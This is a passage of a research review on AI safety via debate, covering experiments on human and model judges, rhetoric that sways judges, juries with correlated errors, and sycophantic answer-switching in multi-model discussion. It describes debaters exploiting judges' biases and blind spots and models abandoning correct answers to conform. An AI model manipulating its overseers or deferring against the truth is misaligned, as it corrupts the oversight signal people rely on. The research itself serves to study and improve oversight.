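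These results are weaker evidence about prejudice than the human results. Carro and colleagues instructed each model to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues also gave model judges personas, and those judges reached 78.5% accuracy, better than either people or models without personas. Carro and colleagues' instructed models scored well below that, possibly because the false belief suppressed their knowledge.

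### Rhetoric on either side

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied how debaters can influence a judge, beyond the judge's prior beliefs. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had one model accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. Both models knew the story and were told not to invent facts. The judges, who had not read the story, saw an opening statement, an argument and a rebuttal from each side.

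The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal by making the speeches longer, adding legal and technical jargon, inserting fallacies such as false dilemmas, or exploiting anchoring, the tendency to judge later information by what came first. They applied each of these four techniques to the culprit's side in some debates and to the innocent suspect's side in others. Each of the four stories had one unaltered debate and two versions of each combination of technique and side, for a total of 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

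To separate the effect of the rhetoric from the merits of the case, Liu and colleagues modelled the probability that a participant chose side A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α* + *βX*)),

where *X* is 1 if side A used the technique, −1 if side B did and 0 if neither did. The constant *α* captures any general preference for side A, and *β* captures the pull of the rhetoric. The estimated effect was a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If two sides are otherwise evenly matched, the one using the rhetoric would win about 59% of the time.

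The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but there were too few participants to rule out zero effect for any single technique. The longer speeches also gave an extra supporting reason, so part of their apparent advantage may have been legitimate.

Two features of the design probably made the rhetoric look stronger than it would be in a typical debate. Liu and colleagues first tried each rewritten debate on six model judges, and kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore come from rhetoric that had already worked on at least one model. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent was answering the original argument and could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon, which it could have done in a live debate.

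Only 30% of participants correctly identified, unaided, which side used the rhetoric, so a warning from an opponent might matter. Those who identified it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have weakened its effect, or more careful readers may have been both better at spotting it and harder to persuade.

Training, on the other hand, would try far more than four techniques against the judge.

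### What a side-neutral bias does to the reward

A judge's bias toward rhetoric may do little harm if it helps both sides equally, since two copies of a model will both learn to exploit it. Suppose the true side wins 60% of debates when neither debater uses rhetoric, and that using rhetoric alone raises a debater's win rate by 8.6 percentage points. If only the dishonest debater uses it, the true side wins 51.4%, and the incentive to be honest nearly vanishes. Once both use it, the effects roughly cancel and the true side again wins about 60%, so the bias does not make lying a winning strategy.

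It does change what else the model learns. With these numbers, a debater that opens with the truth instead of a falsehood gains 10 points, whatever its opponent does. A debater that adopts the rhetoric gains 8.6 points, so training reinforces the two almost equally. The rhetoric is probably easier to learn, as persuasive tricks were for the proposers that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic. The winning model may then be both truthful and manipulative, like the critics that learned to write in capitals.

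There are two further problems. Until both debaters have fully learned the technique, many verdicts depend on which one happens to use it more, which makes verdicts a noisier signal of the truth. Rhetoric on both sides may also take up so much of the judge's attention that the true side's 60% falls. Liu and colleagues never manipulated both sides of the same debate, so their data can't show whether this drop occurs.

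Speaking first is another advantage unrelated to truth. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63% of debates when it was right and 59% when it was wrong. Being right added only 4 points in either position, while going first added 22. There were only four stories, and the order never changed within a story, so the difference could partly reflect which stories were easier. Running each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did for their model judges, can remove this kind of advantage. It can't remove the effect of a shared misconception, which favors the same answer in either order.

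### Why a jury might help, and when it can't

Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. In a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), he proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy. However, he warns that combining the jurors' votes can amplify a shared bias if their errors are correlated.

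A majority vote among independent jurors is more accurate than a single juror only if each is right more than half the time. Seven jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict 87% of the time. If each is right 44.4% of the time, like the judges with mistaken beliefs, the majority is right only 38% of the time. The second jury does worse than any one of its members, even though they vote independently, because they all lean towards the same wrong answer.

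When errors are correlated, extra jurors also add less than their number suggests. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this to nine model judges on a labelling task with known answers. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about a thousand items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

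Panels of models seem to reduce some stylistic biases. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) finds that when comparing responses for safety, a well-chosen jury of models is much less sensitive than single models to superficial features of the text. But apologetic wording and the order of the responses still swayed the best jury.

### Juries and panels in practice

After their experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted human participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. Simple majorities would have been right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

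Most of that improvement comes from the debate, and voting magnifies it. If three independent people are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right 42.5% of the time. If each improves by 15 points to 60%, the majority improves by 22 points to 64.8%. But the vote itself seems to have added only a few points, since 61.3% of individual judgments in the pooled data were right, compared with the final 65.3%.

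The group results also support Voudouris's warning. After the debate, simple majorities were right 83.3% of the time in groups where most members had a correct general belief, but only 41.7% of the time where most had a mistaken one. Debate had raised the second figure from 19.4%, but a developer who trained on those groups' verdicts would still reward the wrong answer on most questions.

In a separate condition, participants read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

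With model judges, neither voting nor a forced consensus significantly improved accuracy, and panels of seven were no better than panels of three. Most of these panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some given a mistaken belief in their instructions and the rest a correct one. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels where most copies had the correct belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

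When the judges discussed a debate without having to agree, those in the minority often switched to the majority's answer. Carro and colleagues compared how often minority judges gave up right answers with how often they gave up wrong ones.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who switched to the wrong answer | Mistaken minority judges who switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
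| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges with the right answer gave way more often than those with the wrong answer, even though in the three-judge panels they had reported slightly higher confidence. This fits poorly with the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since both sides used the same model and had the same opportunity to argue. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers may have been more persuasive, or that the copies with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more rigidly. The evidence is modest, because this difference is not significant in the three-judge panels once they account for confidence.

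Mixed panels, which drew on five different models, reversed the pattern. The reversal is clear with seven judges but could be chance with three. Discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, the only clear improvement among the model panels. The same judges had scored 61.3% before reading the debate, so the debate and discussion together raised their accuracy by only three percentage points.

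This supports Voudouris's condition that jurors should err differently, but it doesn't show how to meet it. The mixed judges differed in both their underlying models and their assigned demographic personas, so either difference could explain the result. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, although among people voting did better than discussion. Their debaters also defended assigned statements, so the debaters could not look for a question on which the whole panel would be wrong. Debaters trained against a fixed jury would have a reason to find such questions.

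## Does discussion among models correct shared errors?

In peer discussion, models read one another's answers, revise their own, and then vote. The same models could vote without discussion, using far less compute. Discussion is worth the extra compute only if it makes the vote more accurate.

### What a vote gains from independence

Suppose three models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of questions, and all three are wrong on 0.3³ = 2.7%. If they always err on the same questions, the majority is right on 70%, no more than a single model, and all three are wrong on 30%.

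Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. If three models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, an answer they all give is right at least 34.3 / (34.3 + 2.7), or 93%, of the time. If they always err together, an answer they all give is right 70% of the time, the same as an answer from one model.

Three voters whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.5 independent voters, according to the formula given earlier for panels of judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

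Different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in more than 100 open-weight models.

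In the benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the group may explain part of that gap, but if most of the fifteen were usually right and their errors were independent, the vote would be right on nearly every question. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though some model was right. Discussion might do better than voting, because a model with the right answer can explain it to the others.

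### A theorem in which discussion is neutral

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a reason to doubt that discussion corrects shared errors. They treat a model's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The model's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. The model adds one to an answer's count each time it reads that answer from a peer.

Suppose a model's counts are 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 2/3. It reads one answer from a peer with the same belief. With probability 2/3 the peer is right, the counts become 3 and 1, and the belief rises to 3/4. With probability 1/3 the peer is wrong, the counts become 2 and 2, and the belief falls to 1/2. The expected belief after reading is

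2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3,

exactly what it was before. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. Any one discussion may move the model towards the truth or away from it, but over many questions the movements cancel.

The theorem requires each model's belief to equal the average belief of the peers it reads. Copies of one model that all see the same answers meet this condition. If the peer in the example had a belief of 0.9, the reader's expected belief would rise to 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.725. But that better-informed peer would also be reading the less-informed model. For groups whose members differ, Choi and colleagues extend the theorem by defining a collective measure of belief that is also a martingale.

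Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even when each model's average accuracy stays the same. Suppose three copies of a model each start with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one. Each copy is right 66.7% of the time, and their majority vote is right 74.1% of the time. Each copy then adds all three first-round answers to its counts. Its average accuracy is still 66.7%, but the accuracy of the vote drops to 72.4%. This happens because any chance errors in the first round now affect all three copies, so their errors are no longer independent.

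The theorem's main weakness is that it ignores arguments, so a careful derivation counts the same as a bare guess. Real models could do better if they gave more weight to good reasoning, so Choi and colleagues also ran experiments. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The experiments used three patterns of communication, each at three lengths.

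| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five copies, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best of the nine discussion designs | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst of the nine discussion designs | 65.5% | 56.7% |

The average accuracy of the individual copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. Discussion beat the vote on some benchmarks. On common-sense questions, for example, the Qwen copies reached 85.7% after two rounds, compared with 83.0% for the vote. On arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time, but longer discussions in which every copy read all the others' responses lowered this to 67%, worse than a single copy's 81%. Neutral drift alone should not cause such a loss. One possible cause is the limit of 512 tokens per response. Batra and colleagues found that this limit cut off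 28% to 50% of a newer Qwen model's responses before the final answer.

These models are small and old, but voting also matched or slightly beat discussion with the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two benchmarks. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared five discussion methods on nine benchmarks and found that none consistently beat simpler single-model methods, even when given more computation.

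### Echo chambers

Even when discussion has no effect on average, it can do harm on questions where most of the group is wrong. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) proves that discussion among models with similar abilities or similar answers can converge on the majority opinion. When that opinion comes from a shared misconception, the models reinforce each other's error, and those in the correct minority switch to the wrong answer. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) attributes this to the combination of each model's existing bias towards the error and the reinforcement that bias gets from every peer that agrees.

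Suppose a model gives a false answer a probability of 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, and doubles those odds for each peer that chose the same answer. After two such peers the odds are 6 to 1, or 86%. After four they are 24 to 1, or 96%. Doubling would be reasonable if the peers had reached their answers independently. But if they are copies that chose the answer because of the same initial lean, their agreement adds no information, and the model's increased confidence is unfounded.

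Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, asks when a slight lean grows into a near-unanimous one, using equations that physicists developed for magnets. Let *m* be the group's average opinion on a question with two options, from −1 if every model picks the first to 1 if every model picks the second. Leaving out random noise, the next round's average is

*m*′ = tanh((*λz m* + *b*) / *T*),

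where *λ* is how strongly a model conforms, *z* is the number of peers it reads, *b* is its own bias and *T* is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random as it rises. In a very large group, behaviour changes abruptly when *λz*/*T* passes 1.

With a slight bias (*b*/*T* = 0.05), 52.5% of models would choose the second option without any influence from each other. Discussion raises that share to about 55% if *λz*/*T* is 0.5 and about 98% if it is 2. The change is gradual in groups of three to ten models, but more conformity, more peers or less randomness still makes it easier for a small bias to dominate.

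Okawa's experiments mostly fit this pattern. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano drew up investment portfolios. At low temperatures, they converged on a large share of American stocks within a round or two and earned lower returns. Groups that compared pairs of chatbot answers came to prefer answers written by their own model and agreed less with human raters. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek reached weaker consensus than groups of three copies of any one of them.

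Some of the tests, such as choosing between the symbols O and I, have no right answer, so they show how a bias becomes a norm, not how a group loses a correct answer. Okawa also estimated each model's conformity from its behaviour. The estimates were positive for Llama and DeepSeek but negative for the GPT models, so when GPT models agree, the cause may be a bias each has at low temperature rather than pressure from one another.

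### Reading peers compared with thinking alone

In their October 2026 experiments, Batra and colleagues compared discussion with what they call reflection, the control described earlier in which the same models reconsider alone for the same number of rounds.

The study used 2,400 questions, a third on knowledge and reasoning, a third on values and moral judgement, and a third on safety, such as whether to refuse a harmful request. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer, though for many questions this is an expected behaviour rather than a fact. Three copies of the same model discussed each question for three rounds. The models tested were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

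| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right, first vote → after discussion | 88.0% → 89.2% | 77.3% → 77.8% | up 1.2 points |
| All three give the same wrong answer, after reflection → after discussion | 6.6% → 9.8% | 11.8% → 19.2% | up 3.6 points |
| Effective voters, after reflection → after discussion | 1.31 → 1.07 | 1.62 → 1.07 | 1.27 → 1.07 |
| Changed answers already fixed before any reasoning, reflection → discussion | 22.3% → 65.4% | 35.4% → 52.4% | 12.6% → 48.5% |

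Discussion made the vote slightly more accurate with Qwen and Gemma. The gain with Llama is too small to distinguish from zero, as accuracy rose on safety questions (73.9% to 78.1%) but fell on knowledge questions (75.7% to 71.6%). These figures exclude questions where a program could not read every copy's answer. Including those questions raises the apparent gain to about three points, mainly because unreadable answers were most common in the first round and counted against the first vote.

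With all three models, unanimous wrong answers were more common after discussion than after reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. After discussion, the majority answer of the three Qwen copies was wrong on 10.8% of questions, and all three copies gave the same wrong answer on 9.8%. About 90% of the Qwen group's mistakes were therefore unanimous, compared with about 86% for Llama.

In a longer experiment on 600 questions, the Qwen copies disagreed on 16.4% of questions after twelve rounds of reflection, but on only 0.7% after twelve rounds of discussion. Checking every split vote after discussion would therefore have covered almost none of the questions.

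Batra and colleagues measure this loss in effective voters. After three rounds of discussion, three copies were worth 1.07 independent voters, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. Part of any such correlation arises because the same questions tend to be easy or hard for every copy. But the drop was also large on questions where the copies had disagreed at first. On those questions, three copies were worth 1.15 to 1.33 voters after discussion and 1.80 to 2.34 after reflection. By the twelfth round, the figures were 1.02 to 1.07 for discussion and 1.70 to 2.10 for reflection.

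A low number of effective voters doesn't prove that discussion did harm. If three models pooled their information and always settled on the best-supported answer, they would also be right and wrong together and count as one voter, but their answers would be better. Here the number of effective voters fell almost to one, while accuracy rose by only about one point.

### Where the agreement comes from

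Batra and colleagues tested when models change their answers by forcing them to answer after reading their peers' messages but before writing any reasoning. Among the Qwen copies that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% in the reflection condition. Inserting neutral filler text before the forced answer made little difference, so the number of words between reading and answering doesn't explain the result.

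Much of the reasoning that models write in a discussion therefore seems to elaborate a decision they have already made. The reasons a model gives in the transcript for changing its answer may be a justification written afterwards. The finding doesn't show whether deference or argument causes these changes, because a model could take in a good argument while reading it.

Most agreement formed around whichever answer was ahead at the start. When the copies began split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. With Qwen, the share was 76% whether the groups ended right or wrong.

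A correct minority may still have an advantage over a mistaken one, depending on how many groups end right. Suppose that 60 of 100 groups end right and 40 end wrong, with only two possible answers. The minority won in 24% of each, which makes about 14 wins for correct minorities and 10 for mistaken ones. Correct minorities would then have won 14 of the 45 groups in which the majority was initially wrong, or 32%, and mistaken minorities 10 of the other 55, or 17%. So correct minorities can win more often than mistaken ones and still lose most of the time. When the first majority was wrong, the Qwen copies ended unanimous on that same wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% after reflection.

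More rounds of discussion did not help. In the twelve-round experiment, 90% of Qwen groups made no further changes after the first round. Between the sixth and eleventh rounds, the models generated about eight million tokens, but their answers hardly changed.

Batra and colleagues tested three modestly sized open models in one discussion format. The models had the same instructions and no tools for checking claims, so stronger models or models with such tools might produce different results.

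### An error that every copy repeats

Estimation problems show more directly why talking can fail to remove a shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used questions that call for a rough calculation, where an answer can be off by a factor of ten or a thousand. They collected 2.51 million answers from fifteen open models and measured each error in powers of ten. They then divided it into three parts:

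error = *μ* + *c* + *u*,

where *μ* is the model's overall bias, *c* is the additional error that all its answers to a particular question have in common, and *u* is what varies from one attempt to the next.

Averaging a model's attempts removes the scatter among them but not the error they share. If the true value is a million and the attempts scatter around ten thousand, the average will still be about ten thousand. In these experiments, the error shared by all attempts at a question accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variation in error, so thirty copies were worth about 1.1 independent voters (30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906)). Teams of thirty reduced a single model's error by a median of 1.7%. If the attempts had scattered around the true value, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

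For a given question, the copies' remaining errors were uncorrelated, as one would want from independent attempts, but their answers were all centered on the same wrong number.

Three rounds of discussion reduced the disagreement within teams of five copies by 93%. For twelve of the fifteen models, at least three of the five copies ended with the same number on at least half of the questions. The error the copies shared fell by a median of only 0.9%. Discussion and averaging together made the team's estimate 2.1% more accurate than a single copy's, but took fifteen times the computation. In a second set of runs, copies that revised their answers alone improved at least as much as copies that read their peers' answers.

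Raising the temperature did not help either. It made the copies' answers more varied but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. This need not conflict with Okawa's results. Randomness can stop a group from settling on an option that its members only slightly prefer, but if every attempt is wrong in the same direction, it only spreads the attempts around the wrong value.

Combining different models worked better. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each one. However, none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. A developer with one clearly better model would probably not be helped by adding weaker ones for variety. Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about discussion in mixed teams, because a software fault showed some models incorrect versions of their peers' answers.

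### Starting with a correct answer

Other researchers accept that ordinary discussion is often neutral and look for conditions under which it moves models towards the truth. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, contrast Choi and colleagues' theorem with one from 2025 by Hu and colleagues, who proved that discussion beats the initial vote if at least one model's first response fits the truth better than it fits any alternative and some technical conditions hold.

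The two theorems differ in how far a single response can shift a model's belief. Suppose a model has no initial preference and reads two responses giving the same wrong answer, each of which doubles the odds against the truth. It also reads a sound derivation of the right answer, which multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by ten because such a derivation would be very unlikely if the answer were false. The model ends with odds of 10 to 4 for the truth, or 71%, even though two of the three responses were wrong. If each response instead added one ball, the wrong answer would gain two balls and the right answer one.

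Discussion can correct shared errors only if models recognise a sound derivation when they read one. The theorem assumes that they do, but the lock-in that Batra and colleagues observed suggests that small models often don't, at least when only a minority of them start with the right answer.

Yoa and colleagues also propose holding a discussion only when it is likely to help. A lead model answers first and consults a peer only if the probabilities of the words in its answer show that it is unsure. This saves computation on easy questions, but it cannot correct a misconception that the lead model holds confidently, because the model then never consults a peer.

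*When Debate Helps* (2026) gives two requirements for debate to help. At least one model must propose a correct answer, and the final step must select answers by checking them rather than counting how many models repeat them. On the Colombian law questions, at least one model proposed a correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the final step did not select answers by checking them.

### Diversity and confidence

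Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to improve both the starting answers and the way models respond to them. They sampled ten starting answers from a model and began the discussion with the five that differed most. The share of questions with at least one correct starting answer rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen-2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama 3.1 8B.

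Choosing the most varied starting answers can weaken a correct majority. If seven of ten samples give the right answer and the other three give three different wrong ones, the most varied five contain the right answer only twice. It is still the most common answer, but it no longer has a majority, and the discussion has to restore it. That may be why this method scored about two points below a plain vote on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with both models. Without any intervention, the variety of starting answers correlated only very weakly with the benefit of discussion, at 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

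For the second part, each model states its confidence from 0 to 10, which its peers take into account. Zhu and colleagues prove that if confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises over the rounds, so the belief is no longer a martingale.

In the earlier example, the reader has counts of 2 and 1. If right answers tend to come with high confidence and add 1.5 to a count, while wrong ones add 0.5, the belief becomes 3.5/4.5 with probability 2/3 and 2/3.5 with probability 1/3. Its expected value rises from 0.67 to 0.71. If the weights are reversed, so that wrong answers are the confident ones, the expected value drops to 0.62. Confidence that is informative on average can therefore still lower the expected belief in the right answer on questions where models share a misconception and state it with high confidence.

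Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues used an answer key to train theirs to state accurate confidence and to use their peers' stated confidence. The averages below cover six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Vote of five copies | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary discussion | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Discussion from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
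| Discussion with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Ordinary discussion again did worse than a vote, but discussion with trained confidence beat the vote by 1.3 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama. Part of that lead may come from training on questions like those in the test, which the voting copies did not receive. But the gains were at least as large on the two benchmarks left out of training. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama's score rose from 29.0% to 35.2%.

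Choi and colleagues found a larger potential gain by using the answer key during the discussion. Once a copy gave the right answer, they froze that answer so that its peers could not change it. After five rounds, the Qwen copies' average accuracy was 82.9%, six points above the 76.9% from voting without discussion. Copies evidently do reach right answers during discussion, and accuracy would rise if they kept them. Without a key, the researchers had to protect the majority's answer instead, either by freezing copies that agreed with it or by having copies adopt it 30% of the time. That improved on ordinary discussion but reached at most 76.3%, slightly below the vote.

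Discussion between different models has also produced only small gains over voting. *HCP-MAD* (2026) combines such a discussion with a weighted vote and scores 54.04% on GPQA, compared with 52.53% for a simple vote of independent models. If the test was the common 198-question version, those scores are 107 and 104 correct answers.

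## Do models change their answers out of sycophancy?

Models often abandon correct answers during a discussion, and researchers commonly blame sycophancy. Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's ratings of responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People may give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, so a model could learn to agree with users and then do the same with other models. But a model can also abandon a correct answer for other reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

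| Possible cause | Test | Remedy if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Learned agreeableness | Compare a model before and after preference training | Change the training |
| Conformity to a majority | Show peers' answers without reasons and vary how many peers give each answer | Hide the count or make sure that someone dissents |
| A plausible argument | Keep the peers' answers fixed and vary their reasoning | Check arguments before relying on them |
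| Instability | Ask again without showing any peer's answer | Sample more answers at the start and vote |

These causes can combine. A model that is unsure of its answer may change it in response to even a weak argument or a small majority.

### Stronger models with weaker partners

Wynn and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B into ten different groups of three. Each group answered common-sense questions, exam questions from MMLU and school mathematics problems, with two rounds of discussion. In 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test, the majority vote was less accurate after the discussion than before. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but on the common-sense questions all ten groups got worse.

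The losses were large in some groups where stronger models outnumbered a weaker one. A group with two copies of Llama and one of Mistral fell from 51.8% to 43.6% on MMLU and from 82.6% to 75.8% on the mathematics problems. But a group with one copy of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU.

In Wynn and colleagues' debates, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and in many groups accuracy kept falling from one round to the next. Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither peer shared it. This looks like conformity, but it could also happen if the models' answers were unstable. A model is more likely to be alone in its answer on a question it finds hard, and it might also have changed that answer if asked again without seeing its peers' responses. Wynn and colleagues did not run that control.

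### A payoff that exists only in the prompt

Wynn and colleagues tested whether an incentive to be correct would reduce harmful flips, because political scientists had found that paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias in surveys. They told each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 if its answer matched the true one and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximize the total. This did not significantly reduce harmful flips, and in many cases they increased.

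The result is only weak evidence against sycophancy. Paying survey respondents can make their answers more accurate because some of them know the right answer but prefer one that suits their party. The prompt gave the models no new information about which answer was right, and the models received no payment.

Stating an incentive in a prompt also differs from training a model on it, because a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model may have learned to agree during training, and it can keep agreeing despite the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that asking for correctness is not enough, but it doesn't test whether rewarding correctness during training would work.

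### Agreeable and combative debaters

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* measures sycophancy between models in three ways. The disagreement collapse rate considers questions on which the models start out divided and at least one is right, and measures how often they fail to reach unanimous agreement on the right answer. The negative agreement rate is how often a model abandons a right answer during a disagreement. For the sycophancy score, GPT-5-mini reads the discussion and rates each model from 0 (reasoning independently) to 100 (only echoing the other models).

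When two copies of Qwen3-32B discussed common-sense questions for five rounds, the collapse rate was 82%. Their accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 85.5% for one copy working alone. With three copies the collapse rate was 43%, and accuracy was about the same as for one copy.

The collapse rate also counts disagreements that were never resolved, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that models gave in. Two debaters who never changed their answers would have a rate of 100%.

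The paper's main evidence that sycophancy causes the losses is a correlation of 0.90 between the negative agreement rate and the sycophancy score. Part of this correlation probably comes from how sycophancy is scored, because the grader is more likely to call a model an echo when it adopts a peer's answer than when it keeps its own. The grader also uses the written reasoning to judge whether a model is independent, which is unreliable if models often settle on an answer while reading their peers, as Batra and colleagues found.

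A more direct test uses prompts to set how agreeable each debater is, on an eight-point scale from a "troublemaker" who readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first. The table shows accuracy on the common-sense questions.

| Pair | No instruction | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen3-32B | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

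The worst combinations usually consisted of very agreeable debaters. The paper recommends mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, although the best result for the Qwen and Llama pair came from two troublemakers. On harder exam questions, the gap between the best and worst combinations reached 5.9 points.

Asking models to agree more therefore does some harm, although asking them to agree less hardly helps. Even the best combinations in the table scored below the 85.5% that Qwen reached alone, and some of their small gain must be luck, since the researchers picked the best of 45 or 81 combinations. Either agreeableness explains only part of the loss, or a prompt can't remove the agreeableness that models learned in training.

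The same instructions made little difference to a judge that chose between the debaters' answers. On the common-sense questions, accuracy stayed around 86% to 87% whether the judge was told to be agreeable or independent. Judges with higher sycophancy scores sided with wrong answers more often, but the correlation (0.64) was weaker than for debaters.

### Asking again without peers

Two studies from 2026 include the control that the earlier experiments lacked. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave teams of ten copies of a small model three rounds to answer difficult arithmetic problems and exam questions. In one condition, the copies read one another's answers and reasoning. In a second, each copy revised its own answer alone. In a third, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether any extra text would have the same effect.

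| Test and model | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Exam questions, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

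Revising alone was more accurate than discussion in all six cases, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Discussion also used two to three times as many tokens. The smaller differences are less certain than the paper's error margins suggest, because in every row except the first, those margins were calculated as if three runs on the same 100 problems were 300 different problems.

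On arithmetic, Qwen copies did slightly better in the control, where they revised their answers alone, than they did after discussion. Both more than doubled the 25.6% accuracy of a single response. Revising alone probably helped because three rounds gave the copies more room to calculate than one response of at most 350 tokens. During the discussion, the copies abandoned 6.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.8% of their wrong ones, but this doesn't look like a success either when compared with the control.

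On arithmetic, an average of 83.5% of the Qwen copies gave the most common answer after discussion, compared with 73.0% after revising alone and 71.4% after reading unrelated reasoning. The peers' messages increased agreement among the copies, as either conformity or persuasion would.

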